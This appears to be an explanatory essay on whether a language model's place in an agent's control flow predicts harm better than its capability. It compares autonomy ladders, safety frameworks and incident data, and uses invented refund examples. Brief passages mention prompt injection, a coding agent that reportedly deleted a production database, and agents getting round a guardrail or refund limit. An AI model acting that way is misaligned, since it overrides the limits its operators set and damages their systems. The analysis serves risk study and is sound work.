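# Does a model's place in an agent's control flow predict risk better than its capability?

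## What is being compared

An AI agent is a program in which a language model's output decides at least some of the program's actions. By this definition, a program that lets the model pick a database query, runs the query and then lets the model choose what to do with the result is an agent, but one that only displays the model's text is not. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition, even among leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks for their users, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which models direct their own processes and use of tools.

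Anthropic's version refers to control flow, which means the order in which a program's steps run and whatever decides that order. In conventional software the programmer decides the order in advance, but in an agent the model makes some of those decisions. The model's control-flow position describes which decisions it makes. This position is a property of the surrounding program, so the same model can have a minor position in one product and a major one in another.

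Whether a model's position predicts harm better than its capability does is a practical question, because people who grade AI risk already answer it differently. Frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers commit themselves to safeguards for their most advanced models, grade risk by capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them and lists capability thresholds among their shared components. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), for example, designates the company's Astra model as its first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework, so the threshold may change. Much guidance on agents grades systems by autonomy instead. *Levels of Autonomy for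 AI Agents*, a governance paper from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, says autonomy can amplify both harms and benefits.

If position in the control flow is the better predictor, a weaker model that runs its own code may deserve more scrutiny than a frontier model that sorts email. But the two approaches overlap. OpenAI's threshold describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access and without a person guiding each step, and these are conditions on the system around the model.

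### The harness and the five-step ladder

A language model by itself turns text into more text. The harness, which some papers call the scaffold, is the software that feeds the model inputs and acts on its outputs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines the harness to exclude both the model's weights and the thing the agent works on, such as the codebase it edits.

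Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, reduce a harness to three procedures. One (C) builds the text that the model sees, another (U) executes the model's action and records the result, and a third (T) decides when to stop. Until T calls a halt, the harness repeats this cycle, where s is the current state and t counts the turns:

cₜ = C(sₜ), then aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ), then (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ)

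The harness assembles a context c, the model π produces an action a, and the harness carries it out, which yields an observation o and a new state. The developer can leave more or less of this cycle to the model. For example, T might stop the program after a single turn regardless of what the model produces, or only when the model signals that it has finished.

Hugging Face, in the documentation for its agent-building library smolagents, graded systems by the model's place in their control flow. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) adapted that grading into a five-level scale as part of their argument that risk rises with autonomy.

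| Step | Example code | What people control | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Everything | Nothing in the program's flow |
| Router | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | How each function works | When it runs |
| Tool call | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | What functions run | How they run |
| Multi-step agent | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | What functions exist | Which run, when and how |
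| Fully autonomous agent | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | Nothing | Everything |

Hugging Face's *What are agents?* uses a surf-trip website as its example, which can illustrate each level of model control. At the lowest level, the model rewrites a trip description and the page displays it. As a router, the model reads a customer's message and sends it either to a search of the knowledge base or to the sales form. A mistake sends the customer to the wrong page, but the developer wrote both pages. As a tool caller, the model picks the weather lookup and fills in the place and date. A customer who has forgotten a passport and may arrive two days late might ask whether surfing on Tuesday is still possible. A multi-step agent can check the weather, then travel distances, then staff availability, adding each result to its memory until it judges that it has enough to answer. At the highest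 level, the model writes a new program and the harness runs it, so the possible actions need not come from a predefined list.

The ladder gives an order, some of it debatable, but does not measure the distance between steps. The tool-call row describes people as controlling which functions run, yet its line of code has the model choosing the tool. The sensible reading is that the developer decides which tools are available and the model chooses among them. The spacing is also partly convention. Hugging Face gives tool calls and loops the same rating, and does the same for agents that start other agents and agents that write code. Mitchell and colleagues put tool calls and loops on separate steps, and treat multi-agent systems as combinations of agents, outside the five steps.

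### Position as a role among several models

Position has a second sense in a system with more than one model. A planner decides the sequence of steps and when to stop, and an executor carries out the steps it receives. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for websites and desktop software. Its planner receives the user's task, the current screen and notes from a memory manager, and writes a plan with one subgoal to pursue next. The executor, called the actor in the paper, turns that subgoal into a click or some typing.

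Roles also differ in their authority and in how much of the task they can see. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) points out that an executor usually works from a narrow instruction and cannot see what the whole job is for. A reviewer, a model that checks other models' output, may have no authority to stop anything.

Models with the same role can control different amounts of the program's flow. In one of Hagag and colleagues' arrangements, the planner writes a plan once and the executor carries it all out with no further contact. In another, the planner takes back control after every action. The executor controls far more of the program's flow in the first arrangement, so a result about roles cannot be assumed to hold for the ladder.

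### Capability, permissions and approval

Capability means how well a model performs tasks, and researchers usually measure it with benchmark scores. For agents, these scores reflect both the model and the harness it runs in. Gertler and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.5's results on SWE-Bench Mobile, where it solved one of 50 coding tasks (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. Anyone who ranks models by capability has to use the same harness for all of them, or they will attribute some of the harness's effect to the model.

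Permissions are the data, accounts and actions that a system can reach, regardless of what decides its steps. Human approval is whether a person must agree before a given action goes ahead. Gertler and colleagues illustrate both with a research agent that works in a web browser. It can search and read without asking, needs the user's consent to sign in, upload a file or submit a form, and cannot run downloaded files. They also separate the approval rules from the sandbox, the technical boundary around files and networks, because either can fail while the other works. An agent can delete the wrong files inside a sound sandbox, and even a cautious approval rule does not contain a process that has escaped the sandbox.

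Autonomy, meaning how much a system does without human involvement, depends on both the model's position in the control flow and whether a person must approve its actions. A model that writes code has the highest position, but it has little autonomy if a person must approve every program before it runs. Even a router, which is near the lowest position, can do serious damage if one of its two branches wires money. A developer who builds a more ambitious agent may also widen its permissions and drop approvals, so evidence about position has to show that permissions and approvals stayed the same.

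### Measures of harm

Attack success rate is the share of test attempts that reach the harmful outcome. Unsafe-action rate is the share of runs in which the agent takes at least one harmful action, whether or not it finishes the task. The two rates can differ a lot for the same runs. Hagag and colleagues gave a single GPT-4o agent 100 harmful browser tasks. The agent refused 75 at the planning stage and one more during execution, took some harmful action in 14 without completing them, and completed 10. The attack success rate was therefore 10% and the unsafe-action rate 24%.

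Outside the laboratory, the most important distinction is between actual harm and proof that harm is possible. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, count harm as realised only when a real party suffered a real consequence. They include a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database. A demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data doesn't count as realised harm, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

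Severity is how bad the harm was, in money, lost records or injury. It is the hardest of these measures to get. Kumar and colleagues had a field for financial loss but left it out of their main analysis because too few sources reported it.

### What "predicts better" requires

One kind of experiment varies a single factor and holds the other fixed: the same model in several structures, or several models in the same structure. This can establish that a factor matters. It cannot rank position against capability unless matching experiments cover both, on the same tasks and with the same measure of harm. A crossed experiment does the ranking directly by running every model in every position. With invented attack success rates, the smallest version looks like this:

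| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 12% | 16% | 14% |
| Code writer | 20% | 48% | 34% |
| Average | 16% | 32% | 24% |

Moving from router to code writer raises the average by 20 points, and moving to the stronger model raises it by 16. The usual measure for comparing such effects is η² ("eta squared"), the share of the variance in outcomes that a factor accounts for. The squared distances of the four cells from the overall average of 24 add up to 800. Position on its own would put the router cells 10 points below the average and the code-writer cells 10 points above it, which gives 4 × 10² = 400, so η² for position is 50%. Capability on its own would put the cells 8 points below or above the average, which gives 4 × 8² = 256, or 32%.

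The remaining 18% is interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Here the stronger model adds 4 points as a router and 28 as a code writer, so capability has no single effect. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in real data, though they measured task success rather than harm. When they regressed success on the logarithm of model size, the slope was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the executor and 5.6 for the memory manager.

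Wang and colleagues divide scores in the same way but add a share for differences between repeated runs. They also prove that, in a balanced design, scores vary more on average across harnesses than across models exactly when the harness's own share is larger than the model's. The interaction doesn't affect which is larger because it adds equally to both.

A factor's share of the variance depends on what the experimenter put in the table. If the stronger model were replaced with one that scores 13% and 22%, barely different from the weaker one, position's share would rise from 50% to 97%, though nothing about routers or code writers would have changed. An experiment with five similar models will make capability look unimportant. A small share can also hide large effects in particular cases. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that the type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the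 variation in safety-benchmark outcomes, yet for one model on one benchmark the choice of scaffold moved the safety score by as much as 47.5 points.

Two complete harnesses differ in their prompts, memory and tool formats as well as in how much control they leave to the model. A "harness effect" therefore combines the effects of all these differences, and the model's place in the control flow is at most one of them. To address this, Wang and colleagues, after comparing five harnesses released by others, built a minimal one in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time.

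Without an experiment, the comparison risks confounding, where two things appear linked because both vary with a third. Suppose the company in the invented table had used its weaker model only as a router and its stronger one only as a code writer. Its records would show attack success rates of 12% and 48%, and nobody could tell from those two numbers how much of the gap came from position rather than capability.

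Among Kumar and colleagues' records of generative systems that acted, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. Much of this rise could come from how the events reached the public, and Kumar and colleagues decline to read it as an effect of autonomy. Their registry mixes events that happened in the world with flaws that researchers found and reported. Across the whole registry, harm was realised in 179 of 202 records of attacks seen in the wild or failures without an attacker, compared with 5 of 285 records of researchers' disclosures and demonstrations. The fully autonomous group has 33 records of the first kind, and the group that needs human approval has two.

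## Autonomy taxonomies and the arguments behind them

### Where the ladder came from

The ladder began as an aid to developers, and its early versions have little to do with harm. In *OpenAI's Bet on a Cognitive Architecture*, Harrison Chase (2023) listed five levels that he saw developers building at LangChain, a company that makes software for agents. The lowest level is a single call to a model, the second is a chain of calls in a fixed order, and the third is a router. The fourth is a state machine, in which the model moves between steps in a loop but the code lists every permitted move. In the fifth, which Chase calls an agent, the model alone decides which steps can follow which.

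*What is a "cognitive architecture"?* (Chase, 2024) puts code without a model at the lowest level and describes unpredictability as rising from the router upward. The developer knows every step in advance up to the chain, but not from the router on, and a program with a loop could in theory call the model without limit. LangChain's *Agent Architecture* reduces the levels to three questions: who decides the output of each step, who decides which step comes next, and who decides what steps are available.

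The questions are more useful than the names, because the definition of the top level has changed. In 2023 Chase counted OpenAI's GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) as agents, although their creators supplied the functions they could call. In 2024 he reserved the top level for systems that decide which steps are available, for instance by changing their own prompts, tools or code. A GPT with a fixed list of functions would now seem to count as a state machine. According to AI Engineer's account of a 2023 talk, Chase presented the levels as provisional.

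Chase also considered who decides what goes into the model's context, a factor the levels leave out. An agent that queries a database needs a list of its tables. The developer can include that list in every prompt or give the model a tool to look it up. Two agents on the same level can differ in this, and Chase found that developers supplied much of the context for the more reliable ones.

Hugging Face published its version in a December 2024 blog post. The original table, which *Agents, agents, better agents…* quotes, had five rows, the last for one agentic workflow starting another, and none for writing code. Mitchell and colleagues put code writing at the top, so they seem to have added the step their conclusion depends on. Hugging Face's documentation has since gained a code-writing row, and its rating for loops has dropped from three stars to two.

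Hugging Face advises developers to use as little agentic behaviour as the task allows, because a fixed workflow removes the errors that an unpredictable model would introduce. This too is advice about reliability. Yet the default agent in smolagents writes its tool calls as Python code, according to Hugging Face's reference pages, while the alternative writes them in JSON, a plain data format. Python lets the model nest one call inside another or save a result for later. If the software that runs the Python restricts it to the listed tools, the code-writing agent may be able to do little more damage than a JSON agent with the same tools.

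### Risk and ceded control

Mitchell and colleagues use levels of autonomy to argue that risks to people grow as users give up control. They also argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems able to write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints".

Their method was a review. They collected statements about what agents are and what good or harm they do, drawing on industry surveys, case studies of deployed systems and news articles. From these they picked out the values that kept coming up and settled on 14, among them accuracy, privacy, safety and equity. They then considered how each value fares as a system climbs the ladder, and sorted the results into three patterns:

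- Inherent risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level. A model that makes up facts will do so even if the program only prints its text.
- Amplified risks get worse as autonomy rises. Privacy is one, since an agent acting for a person may have that person's contacts and calendar.
- Countervailing relationships can go either way. An accurate agent saves more time the more it does, but an inaccurate one leaves people to untangle a cascade of errors.

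Of the 14 values in the main text, nine are marked for amplified risk and the other five are countervailing. Seven of the 14 are also marked for inherent risk, so model quality plays a large part in an argument that is mostly about position.

The argument about accuracy is that errors have worse consequences at higher levels of autonomy. At the lower levels, a mistaken model picks the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent, one mistake leads to the next. A fully autonomous agent can end up pursuing something unrelated to what people wanted.

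The security argument has a more definite mechanism. At the first four levels, developers control the code the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block communication with outside parties. An agent that writes new code can open a breach that no developer foresaw. This is probably the best reason to treat the top level as different in kind. But it depends on where the code runs, because a developer can cut off the agent's network access from outside the program. The definition of full autonomy also includes the words "beyond predefined constraints", which make it partly a question of permissions, so an agent that writes code in a tightly restricted environment might not meet it.

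Mitchell and colleagues ran no agents and counted no incidents, so their marks record judgements about what is likely rather than measured outcomes. The judgements are also not entirely consistent, since the main text marks equity as countervailing and humanlikeness as amplified, while the appendix reverses both.

A bigger problem is that permissions rise with autonomy level in their detailed table. For privacy, a simple processor has "strictly limited data access", while a fully autonomous agent has unrestricted access to every available source. The control flow doesn't require either level of access. A company could give a simple processor every email it holds and ask for summaries, or limit a code-writing agent to a single public file. In the discussion of safety, broader system access, longer chains of action and reduced oversight appear together as one development that makes agents riskier.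 That may well describe how companies build agents, but it doesn't show which of the three causes the harm.

Their closing historical example has the same problem. They recall a 1980 false alarm in which computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people caught the error by checking other warning systems. The case is good evidence for requiring human approval, but it offers little evidence about whether a program should contain a loop.

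Mitchell and colleagues consider arguments for full autonomy. Some supporters think that building complete agents would help explain human intelligence, or that strong AI could offset human error. Others are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like ability, which on some accounts would be fully autonomous by nature. Mitchell and colleagues answer that if anyone builds AGI, people should keep some control over it. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, but about systems that can develop their own objectives. A system that writes code but sticks to its user's request could be fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition but not by this one.

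### Schemes that grade something else

#### Predictable data flow

NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* starts from what an attacker needs. The main threat is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page. To do damage this way, an attacker needs a way to get text into the system and something harmful for that text to trigger.

NVIDIA's levels describe how hard it is to keep the two apart. At level 0, one request leads to one call to one model. At level 1, several calls run in a fixed order. At level 2, a model makes choices at set points, so the path depends on the data, but an analyst can still list every path. Most routers are at this level. Level 3 has loops, and the model decides freely what to call and when to stop.

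The number of possible paths rises sharply at level 3. A router with two branches has two paths to check, while an agent that picks one of five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. That is too many to list, and text that enters at one step can affect any later one. NVIDIA therefore recommends cleaning untrusted data as it arrives and using taint tracing, which marks a run once it has taken in untrusted data and then blocks sensitive tools or asks for fresh authorisation. Where neither is possible, a person should approve each sensitive action.

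NVIDIA states that higher levels of autonomy "do not inherently represent increasing risk". In its experience of securing agents, the risk lies mostly in the tools, and without a sensitive tool the main danger is misinformation, however complex the workflow. A fixed sequence with a dangerous tool can be fairly safe if no untrusted text reaches it, and so can a free-running agent if it has no dangerous tools and someone validates its output. The combination of position and permissions needs close analysis, and a crossed experiment would measure it as an interaction between the two. NVIDIA published no measurements with this claim, but it is more specific and easier to test than the claim that risk rises with autonomy.

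#### The user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang name five levels of autonomy after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

To show that autonomy is a design choice, they keep one agent fixed and change only the user's role. The agent has a frontier model, can browse the web and run code, and has to explain the effect of generative AI on the US economy. As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries or completes lines of code. As a collaborator, the user shares the tasks with the agent and can edit the plan or take over at any point. As a consultant, the user can pause the agent and ask for changes while it plans and carries out the work, but may have no way to take control directly.

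Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. They also separate autonomy from capability, since a strong model can be made to consult its user before every action and a weak one can work alone on a simple task. They suggest that evaluators measure autonomy separately from capability, and that an independent body issue certificates stating how autonomously an agent behaves.

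#### Available actions

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed at GovTech Singapore and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. In the framework, a capability is an action that the system can take on its own, such as running code or making a payment, rather than a benchmark score. Connecting a payment service therefore gives a system a new capability even if the model stays the same.

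The framework divides the sources of risk into components, design and capabilities. Components include the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory. Design covers how the agents connect, what each may access and how people monitor them. An organisation then builds a register that lists each risk's source, way of failing and resulting hazard. One entry links internet access to manipulation by outsiders, because a malicious website could plant instructions that the agent follows.

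Khoo and colleagues cover a model's place in the control flow under both architecture and capabilities such as planning and delegation, without giving it a separate scale. They assert that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier, which makes their list of capabilities something like an inventory of permissions. They also object that the kind of threat modelling NVIDIA proposes is too complex for many developers and that its controls rely heavily on human oversight.

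#### Adding the model's ability

Two further schemes include capability. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), pair levels of capability with levels of autonomy that run from no AI to AI as an agent. More capability makes higher autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), give each system a profile on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how far it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality. A profile is harder to use as a threshold than a single number, but it doesn't require ranking dissimilar systems on one scale.

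### One agent in several schemes

Suppose the surf-trip company runs a support agent. It reads a customer's message and chooses among three functions: looking up a booking, sending a reply, and refunding up to $100. It repeats this until it judges the case closed. No employee approves its actions, though a manager can watch the logs.

| Scheme | Where the agent falls | If staff must approve each refund | If the refund limit drops to $2 |
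|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Multi-step agent, one below the top | No change | No change |
| Chase (2024 levels) | State machine, one below the top | No change | No change |
| NVIDIA | Level 3, the top, with a sensitive tool | Still level 3, with a recommended control added | Still level 3, with a less dangerous tool |
| Feng and colleagues | User as observer, the top | User as approver | No change |
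| Khoo and colleagues | No level, but able to make business transactions | Arguably no longer able to do so on its own | Still able to do so, within tighter limits |

Cutting the refund limit by 98% changes no level in the table. The cut matters only in schemes that also cover tools or access. It would presumably lower the agent's efficacy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions. Replacing the model with a much better one would also change no level in the table, though it could raise the capability level under Morris and colleagues' scheme without changing the autonomy level.

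The schemes differ most on code. If a model writes programs and a person approves each one before it runs, Mitchell and colleagues' scheme places the model at or near the top, while Feng and colleagues would put it at approver or lower. Feng and colleagues' example agent can run code at all five of their levels.

Mitchell and colleagues place the big step in autonomy where the model starts writing code, while NVIDIA places it where the program first contains a loop. NVIDIA's level 2 includes both a router and a single tool call at a fixed point, and its level 3 includes both a model that calls tools in a loop and one that writes code. A study of the same systems could therefore find that autonomy predicts harm under one scheme but not under another.

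### The case for capability

The basic argument for grading by capability is that a model cannot carry out an attack beyond its skill, wherever the developer places the model in the control flow. A weak model with permission to run code will still get stuck on the hard parts of breaking into a well-defended network. For harms that need expertise, capability limits how much damage a model can do, which is why frontier safety frameworks use it for their thresholds.

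But an agent can do plenty of harm without expertise. A coding agent reportedly deleted a production database on Replit, which any junior programmer with the same access could have done by accident. Greater capability may even reduce the risk of accidents, because a better model makes fewer mistakes. Anyone who claims that capability predicts harm therefore has to specify the kind of harm.

A second argument is that developers trust more capable models with higher positions in the control flow. In late 2023 Chase wrote that, by all accounts, the agent design was too unreliable for serious applications. Nearly all the useful "autonomous agents" he saw either had more structure than the name suggests or received much of their context from the developer. GPT-Researcher, for instance, always wrote sub-questions, gathered links, summarised them and combined the summaries, in that order. OpenAI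 was betting that the problems with freer agents would go away over time. If they do go away as models improve, capability is one of the causes of a model's position.

This makes "predicts better" harder to define. In a crossed experiment, the experimenter assigns the positions, so the result excludes any effect capability has by getting a model placed in a higher position. A developer choosing a design for an existing model would want that effect excluded, but someone forecasting harm across the industry would want it included. For such a forecast, the experiment could understate the importance of capability.

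Feng and colleagues would reply that developers don't have to give a better model more autonomy. That is true of any one product, but it is less reassuring across a market because, as they say, research and development keep concentrating on automating tasks.

### The case for position

Position has a practical advantage because the developer chooses it. A company that buys access to a model can't precisely reduce the model's capability, but it can quickly replace a loop with a fixed sequence of steps.

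Loops can also be expected to cause more trouble because errors accumulate. If a model gets each decision wrong 2% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 decisions is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. This probably overstates the problem for a good model, because a multi-step agent sees the result of each action and may notice that something has gone wrong. Even without that allowance, a model with a tenth of the errors would have only about a 4% chance of a mistake in 20 decisions. Capability therefore matters more in a long loop, which makes it hard to rank capability against place in the control flow as a predictor of risk.

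Khoo and colleagues cite three 2025 studies for the claim that agents are more prone to unsafe behaviour than the models they are built on. The argument that position in the control flow predicts risk depends on comparisons like this, which hold the model constant. However, turning a model into an agent usually adds tools, memory and new instructions along with control over the program's flow, so position is only one possible explanation for the difference.

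The most serious objection concerns permissions. The router on the surf-trip website seems safe only because the developer made both of its branches harmless.

### An invented example with refunds

A small calculation can separate these factors. All its numbers are invented. The expected loss from mistakes is:

loss = requests × decisions per request × error rate × loss reachable per error

Each system below handles 10,000 requests. The router's mistakes cost $2 each in wasted staff time, and the tool caller can refund up to $100.

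| System | Decisions per request | Error rate | Loss per error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 1 | 2% | $2 | $400 |
| Tool caller | 1 | 2% | $100 | $20,000 |
| Tool caller with a tenfold better model | 1 | 0.2% | $100 | $2,000 |
| Tool caller with refunds capped at $2 | 1 | 2% | $2 | $400 |
| Multi-step agent with refunds capped at $2 | 5 | 2% | $2 | $2,000 |

Permissions account for the whole 50-fold difference in losses between the first two rows, even though the tool caller is also one step above the router on the ladder. Capping refunds at $2 removes the gap, with the same model in the same position. Improving the model helps a lot, but the tool caller still loses five times as much as the router.

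In the last row, position has its own effect on loss. The agent makes five decisions per request, each of which can cost $2, so it loses five times as much as the capped tool caller even though the permissions per decision are the same. A cap on each customer's total refund would remove most of that difference too.

The formula covers accidental errors on a random 2% of requests, but an attacker can cause errors deliberately. If someone finds a message that gets a full refund every time and sends it 10,000 times, the loss is $1 million with the uncapped tool caller and $20,000 with the capped one, whatever the ordinary error rate. A better model may be harder to fool, which would make the attack less likely to work but wouldn't reduce the potential loss.

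The formula also assumes that the developer knows the largest loss a single error can cause. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent might design a process that overrides a guardrail. An agent that found a way around the refund limit could lose far more than $2 at a time, and a more capable model is presumably more likely to find one.

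## Reading a model's position from source code

Source code largely determines what a model controls in a program, so a researcher can measure the model's control-flow position without running the agent. The researcher first finds every call site, where the program sends a request to a model and uses the reply, and then follows each reply through the variables that hold it to the code that uses it. That use determines the model's step on the five-step ladder. The model is a router if its reply decides an `if` condition, a tool caller if the reply supplies a function's name or arguments, a multi-step agent if the reply decides a loop condition, and a code writer if the program executes the reply.

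Reading the source code gives mostly the same result whichever model the program calls, so it measures position independently of capability. It also takes little effort and doesn't require running an unfamiliar agent.

### Three positions in one program

Suppose the surf-trip company's support agent can also draw charts. A simplified version might look like this:

```python
kind = ask_model("Booking, chart or other?", message)

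if kind == "booking":
    notes = []
    while True:
        step = ask_model("What next?", message, notes)
        if step.finished:
            break
        notes.append(TOOLS[step.tool](**step.args))
elif kind == "chart":
    code = ask_model("Write Python for this chart", message)
    run(code)
else:
    forward_to_staff(message)
```

The program calls a model in three places, and all three calls could go to the same model. The first reply, `kind`, only selects a branch, so here the model is a router. In the second reply, `step.finished` ends the loop, `step.tool` picks a function and `step.args` fills in its arguments, so here the model directs a multi-step agent. The program passes the third reply to `run`, which executes it, so here the model is a code writer.

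A researcher who labels the whole program by the model's highest position would call it a code writer. But if 95% of messages concern bookings, that label describes what happens to at most 5% of them. Labelling the program by the model's most common position would hide the one place where the model can do something the developer never listed.

It is better to label each call site separately, although the sites affect one another. For example, a customer who can mislead the router can get a booking message sent to the chart branch. The researcher also has to check what each tool in `TOOLS` does. If one runs shell commands, the model's argument is itself a program, so the tool caller is in practice a code writer.

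In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that real agents are mixed in the same way. They studied 40 popular open-source agents totalling 13.4 million lines of code. They used parsing software to find 1,226 candidate call sites, then used AI agents to narrow these to 496 real ones, split the replies into 917 separate outputs and trace where each output went. Human reviewers checked every stage, in full or on a sample.

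Weng and colleagues call an output decision-relevant if it can affect which operations run or if the program executes it. They classified 437 outputs, or 48%, as decision-relevant. Of these, 401 could affect which operations ran, 66 were passed to an interpreter to be run, and 30 fit both descriptions. At 22% of call sites, the same call produced both decision-relevant and other outputs. For example, one call in TradingAgents, a finance program, selects tools and also writes a report for other models to read.

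Product type is a weak predictor of a model's position. Among the software-engineering agents, the share of outputs that were decision-relevant ranged from 0% to 100%. Tracing each output only to its first use undercounts decision-relevant outputs, because models often pass text to other models, through as many as 12 steps in one program. If the count also covers text that affects a decision only after passing through other models, 54% of outputs are decision-relevant.

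Some routers act as safety checks. STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, uses a model to check whether a user's topic is appropriate and continues unless the model's reply begins with "No".

### Where the trace gets lost

An agent built with a framework may have no visible loop. The developer gives an agent object a list of tools and calls one function, and the framework runs the loop. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that can hand its work to a second agent, which can send email if a person approves. No line of the program calls the email tool from the research agent, so an ordinary analysis would miss the connection.

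AgentFlow handles this with rules for 143 constructs in five frameworks. On a sample of 60 projects, it recovered a median of 17 components and 28 connections per project, while two existing tools recovered at most four components and two connections. Its map shows every path the program permits, which is usually more than the agent will take, so it cannot show whether the research agent will ever hand anything over.

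The model call is another gap, because analysis software follows a value by reading the code that transforms it, and there is no such code for what happens inside a model. According to *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), established tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep therefore lose any path that runs through a model. Analysts can still measure position, since that trace starts from the model's reply, but it is hard for them to tell whether a stranger's text could influence the reply.

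Xu and colleagues address this by labelling each input according to how much of it survives in the output, from an exact copy to nothing, and whether the output is prose, structured data or something executable. The form matters because a dangerous command inside a paragraph of prose cannot be run. With these labels, their method scored 81.7% on a measure that penalises both missed paths and false alarms, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative.

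Language models can help with the tracing, but they tend to miss intermediate steps on long paths. *ACaM* (2026) therefore uses conventional analysis wherever it can and never lets a model's judgement weaken a finding already established from the code. Its method can't cover code that changes itself after deployment, remote components whose source is hidden, or code that the program assembles as it runs.

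### Ten applications scored on five attributes

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues tested whether people could reliably score an agent's autonomy from its code. They used AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents from models that talk to one another and use tools. They chose five attributes, each with three levels. The first two in the table measure an agent's possible impact, and the other three measure oversight. A Docker container is a packaged environment that separates a program from the machine it runs on.

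| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Arbitrary code |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing power | Docker container | Internet and the local machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed in advance | Flexible, with a limit | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user |
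| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Orchestration is the closest of these to control-flow position, but Cihon and colleagues scored it largely from settings that cap the number of rounds or automatic replies. An agent capped at 1,000 rounds would get the middle score and an agent with no cap would get the higher score, even if the model chose the next step the same way in both.

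Three researchers scored five of the most popular projects that depend on AutoGen and five other applications picked for their significance. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By attribute, it was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for the human in the loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. People can also disagree about what belongs in such a sample. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), two annotators deciding which repositories counted as agentic AI reached only 0.32 on a similar measure in their first round.

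The three researchers agreed to give eight of the ten applications the highest score for actions because these applications allow arbitrary code execution. The five-step ladder would put all eight on its top step, but only three of them have unbounded orchestration.

| Application allowing arbitrary code | Orchestration | Environment | Consults the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composio | Fixed | Unconstrained | Never |
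| AutoGen Studio | Flexible, with a limit | Unconstrained | Never |
| Sibyl System | Flexible, with a limit | Unconstrained | Never |
| Dream Team | Flexible, with a limit | Docker container | Never |
| h2oGPT | Flexible, with a limit | Unconstrained | About stopping |
| Letta | No limit | Unconstrained | Never |
| Langflow | No limit | Unconstrained | Never |
| GPT-Academic | No limit | Unconstrained | Always |

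Only Letta and Langflow have the highest score in all three columns. Composio can run any code, but only in a fixed flow, and GPT-Academic has no limit on its rounds but always consults its user. The ladder therefore puts Composio too high if harm depends on loops, and GPT-Academic too high if harm depends on human approval.

The count of eight is less reliable than it looks, because the raters agreed least on the actions attribute. An application got the top score unless its developer had switched off code execution, so the eight all permit it but may not use it much. The raters also had to account for tools that developers had added outside AutoGen.

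A single score for human involvement can also hide differences between a system's agents. Cihon and colleagues say that Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one agent that involves a person, while the agents that do the work run without human involvement. Yet Dream Team's score is "never consults the user" and GraphRAG's is "always".

Cihon and colleagues didn't measure harm, so their scores can't show whether applications with more autonomy cause more of it. They also didn't run the applications, and they suggest comparing code scores with run-time tests as future work. Source code doesn't show which permissions an agent will have once deployed. The same program could log in to a database with an account that can only read records or with one that can delete them. Even when the code specifies a model, it doesn't show how capable that model is.

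### Whether flaws cluster where models write code

Studies of software flaws come closer to measuring risk, though a flaw only makes harm possible. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a systematic review, lists code execution, the position that matters most here, among the gaps in the research.

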